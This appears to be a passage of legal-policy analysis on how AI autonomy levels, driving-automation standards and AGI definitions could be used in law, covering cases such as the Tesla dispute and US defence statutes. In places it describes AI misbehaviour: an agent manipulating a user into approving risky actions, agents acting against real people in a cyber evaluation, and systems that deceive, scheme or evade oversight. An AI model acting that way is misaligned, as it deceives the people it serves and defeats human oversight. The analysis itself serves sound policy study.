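The DeepMind paper that grades general intelligence by percentile also includes a scale of autonomy. The last column of the table below shows what kind of system Morris and colleagues think would likely make each level practical.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Likely to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI |
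| 1: Tool | The human fully controls the task and hands over dull sub-tasks | A grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI are equals and coordinate their goals and tasks | Training with a chess program that analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
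| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that runs itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy without determining it. People may prefer less autonomy than a system could handle, for teaching, examinations, enjoyment or safety. Systems are also sometimes given more autonomy than their capability unlocks. OpenAI's July agents, probably still Emerging AGI, worked unattended, although the table matches such systems only with the Consultant level. Legislators therefore can't safely infer a system's autonomy from its capability.

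The top level is also too narrow for a statute. Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 system acts in line with people's wishes and consults them when it should. That is a sensible engineering goal, but a legal definition that required it would exclude an unattended agent that ignored its owner, which is the agent the legislature most wants to cover.

### Grading the user's role

Feng and colleagues instead look at what is left for the user to do. To show that this doesn't depend on the agent's capability, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, receiving the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

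| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code while the user runs the project | The user controls the whole workflow |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan with the user, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
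| 3: Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without any way to take over |
| 4: Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or approval for a consequential step | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| 5: Observer | Produces the finished report, working around every obstacle | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

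The comparison in *Defining AI Agents* shows that the two scales use some of the same words for different things. "Consultant" describes the AI at DeepMind's Level 2 but the user at Feng and colleagues' Level 3. A contract or statute that mentioned "Level 3" without naming the scale could mean an equal partnership or an agent that does nearly all the work. The same compendium includes a scale that runs from a system performing a single automated task to one performing all tasks without oversight. This scale mixes autonomy with breadth, so the spam filter would rank at the bottom even if nobody supervised it.

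The user-role scale is useful for legal purposes because an inspector can look for a pause button or an approval prompt. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, already adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But a legislature could not copy the scale unchanged, because Feng and colleagues count another AI as a "user". An agent that took all its orders from a second AI would be at Level 1, even with no person involved.

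Level 4 also depends on the approver paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", and about a misaligned agent that gradually persuades a bored user to approve risky actions. An agent that asks for approval 2,000 times in an eight-hour day is formally under human oversight, but its user has only about 14 seconds for each request.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back. Other developers, and other agents, could read the certificate before connecting to the agent.

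The certificate would cover the agent only with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. A developer who added a tool that could alter a database, for example, would have to renew the certificate, though perhaps through a faster procedure. This would be more accurate than a permanent grade, but it could become a heavy burden for a product that changes every week.

Autonomy levels could correct a fault that Feng and colleagues see in some company safety frameworks, which ask whether an agent can earn money entirely by itself. An agent that needs one click of approval to earn money does not meet that criterion, yet it is about as risky as an agent that does.

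An issuer could find the level with the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues suggest. The tester sets a pass mark, *T*, and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent reaches *T*, it is at Level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user offers approvals and rejections, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to reach *T* determines its level.

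They present this as an early idea, and the procedure finds how much help an agent *needs*, while their definition concerns how much involvement its design allows. A developer might build an agent to run alone that gets most of its tasks wrong. It would fail the first round, so it couldn't be at Level 5, and if it improved only with close help, it would earn a reassuringly low grade even though its customers would still leave it running overnight. To certify a ceiling on autonomy, a tester has to check whether the agent can act without permission, however well or badly it acts.

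### Driving automation as the precedent

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. TrustX's framework traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines. The scale with the most legal influence is J3016, the driving standard on which DeepMind's researchers modeled their levels. SAE International, an engineering body, first published it in 2014, largely adopting a German highway institute's levels and adding a sixth for full automation. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

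The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, speed and watching the road, and the "fallback", which is handling a failure or bringing the car to a safe stop.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, each doing one | Driver | Driver | Limited |
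| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled person could drive |

Regulators quickly adopted the scale. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Heavy Duty Trucking reports. *Automated Driving Systems*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, offers makers of Level 3 to 5 systems voluntary guidance on 12 safety design elements. California's rules are binding and in practice apply only to Level 3 and above. A company needs one permit to test such a car on public roads and another to deploy it, and only its employees, contractors or designees may do the testing. It must also disclose every crash on public roads, including those under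 manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy, as the think tank interface explains.

SAE International intended the levels to help lawmakers decide questions of scope, but it describes them as "technical rather than legal" and says that they impose no requirements. The numbers don't rank systems by safety or sophistication. A bigger problem for regulators is that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively establish a system's level. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and the manufacturer usually assigns it.

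The design also determines the human's role. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the person ready to take over. This makes sense for classifying products, since a car shouldn't change category whenever its user falls asleep, but it means that the level is no evidence that anyone is actually watching.

### California's disputes with Uber and Tesla

In December 2016 Uber was offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. According to Fortune (2016), California defined an autonomous vehicle as one with the "capability" to drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Uber argued that the definition did not cover its cars because a driver and an engineer sat in the front seats, ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed. Two days after the DMV's first letter, Neri and Tigno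 (2016), lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars, according to Business Insider's *Uber caves after DMV gives its self-driving cars the death blow*.

Because the rules used the word "capability", they covered a car that could drive itself even when an engineer was on board. But they excluded advanced driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's. By 2020 Tesla was testing City Streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". In a December 2020 letter to the DMV, quoted by The Deep Dive, the company said that even the final release would remain at Level 2.

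Records that the California DMV (2021) released show how officials tried to check this. In March 2021 they asked Tesla about Elon Musk's public statements that Level 5 was coming by the end of the year. CJ Moore, speaking for Tesla's engineers, answered that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that the cars were at Level 2. To reach a higher level, he said, they would have to drive about one or two million miles per driver intervention. The department accepted the classification for the time being and reminded Tesla that it would need permits for Level 3 or above.

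William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that Tesla had classified its software at the wrong level. The standard classifies a system by its design intent, and Tesla's own marketing described a Level 4 system, designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The standard also states that a Level 4 design doesn't become Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising it. If they were right, the roughly 2,000 customers using the software were not lawful testers, since they were driving their own cars, and Tesla had in effect deployed an autonomous vehicle without a permit.

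Widen and Koopman are more convincing about reliability. Moore's figure of a million miles or more is a reason to think the software was bad at driving itself, but under J3016 an incompetent Level 4 system is still Level 4. They are less convincing on whether City Streets and the promised driverless car were the same feature. Levels apply to features, and Tesla had told the department that City Streets would always need a driver. A company may honestly sell an assistance feature now while hoping to replace it with something better. Widen and Koopman answer that Tesla worded its letters carefully and referred to a "final release" that might never come. But when a company improves the same software every few weeks, outsiders cannot easily tell where the old feature ends and the new one begins.

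By January 2022 the California DMV was reconsidering its position, partly because of videos of dangerous use, according to Jackson's *California is revisiting its opinion not to regulate Tesla's Full Self-Driving software*. It eventually ruled against Tesla on different grounds, in December 2025 according to SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'*. The DMV's announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, reports a finding that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. It describes the features as driver assistance, which is what Tesla had told officials all along. Widen and Koopman had predicted that Tesla could not deny it was designing a self-driving car without making its advertising untrue.

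An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA (2021) called the general problem the "level two loophole", meaning that a company testing Level 3 to 5 technology can try to avoid oversight by pointing to the human supervising it. Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, proposed that lawmakers rethink their use of J3016 and instead distinguish test platforms from production vehicles.

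An AI company could use the same loophole more easily, by requiring customers in its terms of service to review every action while selling the agent to people who want to avoid that work. Regulators would also lack a single task with agreed parts, which is what makes J3016 so clear. The standard deliberately leaves out "strategic" decisions such as where to go, but deciding what to do next is much of an AI agent's job, and Feng and colleagues' levels mostly grade that.

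### Aguirre's three properties

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger, as the spam filter shows. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, therefore combines it with generality, meaning breadth of scope, and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three, and defines full AGI as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in each. His proposal sorts systems into five risk tiers. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use.)

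| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Depending on risk and use, possibly safety cases, which national authorities would approve wherever people can use the model |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority that has jurisdiction over the developer | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus independent audits that include attempts to break the system with and without access to its internals. Authorities approve these wherever people can use the model |
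| RT-3 | Strong in all three | That national authority must approve a safety and security plan in advance | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below authorised levels, and meeting specifications that include cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the compute cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

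Liability would follow the same pattern. For a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable, Aguirre wants strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the product would be liable and they would settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a "safe harbour" by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe and controllable, or trained and run with at most a tenth of the capped computing power. Aguirre thinks legislatures could clarify liability much sooner than they could set up a licensing agency, and hopes the threat of liability will persuade companies not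 to build full AGI until they can control it.

He wants legal prohibitions to rest on definitions that are as precise as possible, so he bases his outright ban on compute and uses the vaguer properties only to decide how much scrutiny a permitted system gets. This is a better fit than the precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill, where an open-ended trait can lead to prison. But his compute threshold is also ambiguous. "Any model that also exceeds" could mean any model, including one that only forecasts the weather, or only a model already strong in all three properties.

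The lower tiers depend on the word "strong", which Aguirre defines mostly through examples. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a model does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the model is general. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't. Strong generality means wide scope, success at tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has strong generality, but AlphaFold doesn't. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as an example of both, so it would be in RT-2. Its developer would have to register before training it and would need a safety case and independent audits before releasing it, which seems a lot to require for a program that plays games such as Go.

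A system has strong autonomy if it performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone "can easily" make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but Aguirre thinks GPT-4 did not. The "easily" clause closes the Level 2 loophole, because a system that can easily run without a supervisor still counts when it has one, but it could also merge two of the tiers. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. If so, few general expert-level models would stay in RT-2, and nearly all would need approval before training, when their developers can't yet know how capable they will be.

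The three properties also leave out some of what he fears. He suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if narrow and passive, which reintroduces an item from the capability lists.

### One model, two products

Suppose a company trains a general model that matches experts at many kinds of office work, using less computing power than Aguirre's cap allows. It sells the model as a chat assistant that answers questions but can't open a web page or send a message. It also sells the model as an agent that runs a small firm's purchasing overnight, with access to email and a bank account, and leaves a log for the owner to read in the morning.

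None of the three scales assigns a level to the model. On DeepMind's scale, the assistant is a Consultant and the purchasing agent is close to Level 5. Feng and colleagues would put the assistant at Level 1 and the agent at Level 4 if it stops for approval of large orders, or Level 5 if it can't stop for approval. Under J3016, one driving system can likewise have features at different levels, such as Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking.

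Aguirre's does, and both products end up in RT-3. The assistant doesn't qualify for the safe harbour for passive systems either, because a system is passive only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". The company's own modification shows that a modest one is enough to remove that limit. A competitor that sold only a chat assistant would have a slightly better argument, but would lose that advantage once a customer wrote a short program that fed the model's answers back to it as instructions.

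That customer is a good reason to grade the model. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, the ability to run unattended goes with them, whatever the seller intended. There are also far fewer developers than customers, so a regulator has fewer parties to oversee. And only a rule about models applies inside the laboratory. For example, the agents that acted against real people during the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation were not a product anyone had bought. The drawback is that almost every capable general model gets the top mark for autonomy, so the grade carries no information, and a company that builds in careful approval steps gets no credit for them.

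Grading the product would give that credit. The seller decides whether the purchasing agent has a spending limit, and an inspector can test whether the limit works. Feng and colleagues' certificates essentially grade the product. But Tesla's dispute arose under this approach, when the company described the human's role differently to customers and officials. Grading the product also misses the customer with the short program, who has turned a Level 1 product into something else without telling anybody.

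The argument for grading the deployment is that harm depends on what the agent is connected to and who is supervising it. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and an agent that orders a hospital's drugs might be the same product at the same autonomy level. Only the hospital knows that its pharmacist has just 14 seconds to check an order. But a regulator can't inspect every office that leaves an agent running, and would usually learn of a bad deployment only after it had caused harm. A small firm also can't judge how a model will behave when it runs unattended overnight.

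These arguments support placing different duties on the model, the product and the deployer. Rules on security and pre-release testing should apply to the model, on the presumption that somebody will run it unattended. Rules for the product should require a working off-switch, approval steps that people can realistically follow and, in light of the Tesla example, an accurate name. The law can fairly require whoever deploys an agent to supervise it, though Britain's approach suggests moving liability to the developer once the design leaves the user little to supervise. An autonomy level would do most harm as the trigger for a ban on possessing a model, because the owner, or anyone else with access to the model, could cross the threshold overnight by adding a few lines of code.

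## Definitions in official reports and defence law

Official bodies that study or plan for advanced AI can define it more loosely than a ban could, because they do not have to decide who is criminally liable. In December 2025 the US Congress told senior defence officials to prepare for AGI but did not define the term at all.

### A bill with a definition and a law without one

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The bill defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and contrasts them with narrow systems designed for specific tasks. It does not list the tasks or specify which humans to compare the systems with. The word "potential" is also ambiguous. It may cover only systems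 that have already shown they can match people, which is how DeepMind's levels paper uses the idea, or it may also cover systems that could do so only after more training.

Congress created a similar committee in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. The online archive AGORA reproduces the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The advocacy group ARI traces it to section 1626 of the Senate's version of the act and section 235 of the House's. The committee has the same deadlines and almost the same members as the one in S. 2604, but covers a wider subject.

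| Element | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's subject | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Policy for future systems | No separate duty | A policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI |
| Military use | Applications and implications of AGI | Operational effects of "advanced or general purpose" AI |
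| Adoption strategy | For AGI, with ethical guardrails and new funding methods such as loans and purchase commitments | For "advanced or general purpose" AI, with guardrails that preserve human decisions and the ability to override the AI |
| Hostile use | Threats from AGI and ways to counter it | Threats from advanced AI, including AGI, and ways to counter AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

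ARI says it helped shape both chambers' versions, but neither its account nor DefenseScoop's news report on the compromise text, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, gives a reason for leaving AGI undefined.

Four of the committee's six duties mention AGI, but the section does not define AGI, "advanced" AI or "general purpose" AI. It does define "innovation ecosystem" and "artificial intelligence", the latter by reference to the five overlapping descriptions in the 2019 defence act.

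Readers have already filled these gaps in different ways. DefenseScoop explained AGI using a description from IBM, under which a system must match or exceed people across *any* task. S. 2604 required only *most* cognitive tasks, a much lower standard. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the act, summarises the duties on operational effects and adoption as covering "advanced AI or AGI", although the statute's words are "advanced or general purpose". In European law, a general-purpose model is the kind that already runs ordinary chatbots. Under that meaning, the Pentagon must write a strategy for tools its staff could already use, whereas under the commentary's reading, the strategy may concern systems that nobody has built.

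The first duty partly substitutes for a definition by covering AI "more advanced than any existing" system. This lets the committee avoid arguing about human intelligence, but the comparison needs a date. If "existing" means existing when the act became law in December 2025, the policy has to cover GPT-6 Astra and every other system more advanced than the models of that month. If it means existing when the officials write the policy, the policy covers only the next generation, and each new release removes something from its scope.

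### What is known of the committee's work

The department had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that it had done so or that the committee had met. They don't treat this as proof of neglect, because the act doesn't require the department to announce either event. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027.

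Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Basumallik and colleagues expect that these busy officials may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. But they also think the committee is useful, because a deadline from Congress can force a large bureaucracy to attend to something it would otherwise put off.

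In a letter of 3 March, Senator Jim Banks pressed the department for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested six areas of study (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Most of them don't depend on a definition of AGI. For example, the committee can identify China's most important AI developers, or estimate how well the United States could detect a secret data centre from its power use, cooling and chip purchases, without deciding what counts as general intelligence. Banks also asks whether AI could become so good at AI research that capabilities rise rapidly and one country gains a lasting lead, a question that doesn't need the term AGI because it describes the capability directly.

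He also asks how Chinese leaders think about the opportunities and risks of "so-called" AGI and superintelligence. An American statutory definition might even mislead the committee on this question, because the committee would need to know what Chinese officials mean by the terms.

### Counting users, and grading AGI in tiers

The same defence act also defines a "major" AI system, and this definition is much easier to apply because it can be checked against login records. Section 1533 requires the department to build a standard framework for assessing AI models and to assess all its major systems by 1 January 2028. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, a system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, unless it is used only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not gone into operation.

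The definition depends on how many people use a system, though, and a powerful system may have few users. It would exclude a program that helps 40 analysts plan cyberattacks but include an AI program that books meeting rooms for 5,000 people. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that the exclusions may cover the department's most advanced AI in the settings where mistakes would matter most. Section 1533's definition does very well on precision and practicability but poorly on both of Schuett's tests of inclusion.

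In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an amendment to the next year's defence bill that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment combines a human-equivalence clause, a capability list and levels. AGI would mean systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The domains include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, persuasion, research and development, self-improvement and "model autonomy".

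This definition compares systems with human experts, whereas S. 2604 referred only to human intelligence. But some of the listed domains have no human experts. Nobody is an expert at being an autonomous model, and no person can improve themselves in the way a program might rewrite its own code. An official applying the definition would have to invent a standard for these domains. The word "including" also leaves unclear whether a system must reach expert level in every listed domain or whether the list only gives examples. A system that excelled at science and programming but was useless at persuasion would be AGI only on the second reading.

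Harrigan's amendment would also have the department write and maintain its own definitions of "tiers" of AGI, to guide intelligence gathering, procurement and national strategy. It does not number the tiers or set their boundaries, but it lists the capabilities they should emphasise. This second list adds "strategic deception" and omits persuasion.

Because the department sets the tiers, it can update them easily, and a mistake in them does little harm while they guide only research and war games. But another part of the amendment requires officials to define AI with "critical capabilities" that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands, and to consider borrowing from the nuclear secrecy rules, which restrict who may see information. If officials based such controls on the tiers, definitions written for planning would then determine which engineers could work on a model.

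### International documents

Few official documents outside defence law define AGI, and those that deal with advanced AI tend to describe a related concept instead. An exception is the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which it described as systems that are at least equal to people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI as good as a typical adult at everything would meet the first standard but not the second standard, which is close to what researchers call superintelligence. This inconsistency has no legal effect in a recommendation, but an agency funded to build AGI would not know when it had finished.

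The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, concentrates on risks and capabilities. METR's brief on AGI cites the 2025 edition for three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and for early signs of abilities that could undermine human control, including autonomy, deception, persuasion, scheming and AI research. These abilities form a capability list much like the one Shevlane and colleagues wrote for testers.

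*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI rules outside the United States and China, draws on the 2026 edition and one other source to define "loss of control". The definition covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or get round oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. The last item doesn't belong with the others, because a laboratory could let a model improve itself one step at a time, with an engineer checking each step. Under this definition, that would still count as loss of control as soon as the model succeeded.

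Schwab and colleagues also describe how several international instruments set their scope:

| Document | Systems it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | AI systems in general. Any distinctions depend on the use | Not binding |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | "The most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models | Voluntary |
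| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | AI systems in general | Binding on states that ratify it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Models with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, with a higher tier for high-impact capabilities | Binding on companies that provide the models |

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its recommendation and the Council of Europe's treaty apply the same terms to a film recommender and a frontier model, so neither needs a theory of general intelligence. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Hiroshima Process was the first multilateral instrument to set its scope by capability. The Hiroshima Process's wording is relative, like that of the first duty in section 1535.

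The European Act's definition is the only one in the table that is both binding and aimed at general models. It requires a model to be competent at many tasks but does not compare it with people, so nobody has to measure what share of accountants or translators it outperforms. The definition deliberately covers systems far short of AGI, because the Act regulates models already on sale. The Commission's officials can apply it without deciding whether Brockman or Legg is right about Astra. A company that built an AGI would almost certainly be covered, but its heavier duties would come from the Act's tier for systemic risk, not from the model being an AGI.

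According to Schwab and colleagues, the European Commission's 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act defines general-purpose AI but imposes none of the kinds of rules they were looking for.

### Fifty-two definitions of general-purpose AI

In a study published in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that have influence in AI policy but no frontier developer. The group includes the European Union, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They looked for prohibitions and for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and reporting serious incidents. Of the 101 relevant documents they found, 42 define general-purpose AI or an equivalent, with a total of 52 definitions. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none.

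The researchers compared each definition with six features: large scale, the ability to do a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. The most common feature was the training data, which appears in 22 definitions. Just over two thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose, and instead convey breadth by listing kinds of content. Eighteen have none of the six features, because they define generative AI by what it produces.

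A definition by output is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger. "AI that generates text, images, audio or video" covers both a phone app that turns photographs into cartoons and a model that can break into a hardened network. It might also leave out a system that designed toxic molecules, if a court did not count a chemical structure as one of the listed kinds of content. For some purposes, output is still the right basis for a definition. A legislature worried about faked campaign videos cares whether a machine made them, and the model's skill at chemistry is irrelevant.

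In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that have a definition, a developer has to judge whether a written description fits its model. Only the European Union and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as an amount of training compute, and a power for officials to designate a model by name. Once a model is designated, the company knows for certain that the definition covers it. But the regulator has to keep up with every release, and the company can't know before training whether its model will be designated.

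Schwab and colleagues focus mainly on where the definitions appear. Of the 20 binding laws and regulations they found, five define general-purpose AI or a similar class, compared with nearly half of the guidance documents, strategies and other non-binding texts. They conclude that governments are most precise in non-binding texts, where precision matters least.

That is a fair description of the numbers, but a missing definition is not always a fault. For example, a Brazilian electoral resolution of 2026 places duties on people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and a court can apply it without knowing how general the model was. Strategies also define terms more often because their purpose is to explain. A missing definition matters more where a duty depends on the kind of model, and there the study found another weakness. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, and only four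 describe a complete system in the European Act's sense. Several others mix the two, so it may be unclear whether a duty falls on the company that trained the model or the one that built a product around it.

The researchers chose their jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. They took some of the six features from the European Act, so it is no surprise that only the European Union has all six. The study leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in these areas.

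### The United States renames AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells executive departments to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". A week earlier, according to Roll Call, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

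According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines Super Intelligence as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including spam filters and film recommendation models. The order is not a claim that superintelligence in the research sense has arrived.

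The new term applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. Stanciuc notes that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. According to *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's legal analysis, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It can't alter the meaning of "superintelligence" in the Sanders–Casar bill, since a statute that defines a word is governed by its own definition. But the order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether that definition should replace the one in the code. That period ended on 28 November. If Congress adopted the broad meaning in one law and a narrow one in another, the same word could qualify a company for a research grant under the first and lead to a prison sentence under the second.

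For now, the problem is mostly one of communication. Companies and researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words, but the two forms sound the same. When Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, a listener could have taken this as a remark about the AI industry in general or as a plan to build something beyond human control.

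Giella found that agencies had mostly complied but were still mixing "Super Intelligence" with "AI". A State Department page on its supply-chain initiative describes it as the department's main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence, half of the 12 project descriptions include "AI". As recently as June, Trump had signed an order with the old term in its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

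Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". His usage is closer to the research meaning. If he is right, Congress and the executive branch will use "SI" for different sets of systems.

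The Pentagon's committee could run into this problem in January. The order appears to cover its report, but the committee's statutory name still includes the words "Artificial Intelligence". Banks has also asked the committee about Chinese views of superintelligence. If the report uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, it will need another term for what he asked about.

### Should a planning law define AGI?

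The committee has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it, and its forecasts won't be much use unless readers know what it means by AGI. Suppose one Pentagon team concludes that China could have AGI in 2028, meaning a system that can do most office work, and another concludes that the United States won't have it before 2035, meaning a system that can do everything a person can. Both estimates could be consistent with an American lead, but a Secretary of Defense who didn't know that the definitions differed might think China was seven years ahead.

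A shared definition would prevent that mistake, but the one in S. 2604 might not have, because both teams could accept "most cognitive tasks" and still choose different tasks. Congress therefore lost less precision by leaving that definition out than it might seem.

In section 1533, Congress left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Basumallik and colleagues understand why legislators avoided fixed performance standards, which soon go out of date and are hard to amend, but they think that vague terms and long deadlines will make it difficult for Congress to judge the department's progress. The same problem applies to the AGI committee. Officials could define AGI so strictly that it looked decades away if they preferred to do little, or loosely enough that existing chatbots qualified if they wanted to buy more of them.

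However, a definition written for planning may be reused in other laws. Later drafters copied the 2019 defence act's description of AI into laws that needed more precision, and section 1535 borrows it too. Harrigan's amendment would put a definition of AGI into the same section of the 2019 act, where anyone looking for ready-made wording would find it. (It would also renumber that section's subsection (g) as (h), although section 1535 refers to subsection (g) for the meaning of "artificial intelligence".) If a phrase such as "a wide variety of domains" were copied into a criminal statute, engineers would have to guess what it covered.

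It would probably be better for a planning law to leave AGI undefined and require officials to publish the definition they use. METR's brief takes a couple of pages to set out the rival definitions and give its own, which is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. Readers who prefer another definition then know what they are disagreeing with. Congress could also list a few capabilities that officials must consider whatever definition they choose, as Banks's letter does informally. Officials who chose a demanding definition of AGI then couldn't ignore a system that is already good at hacking.

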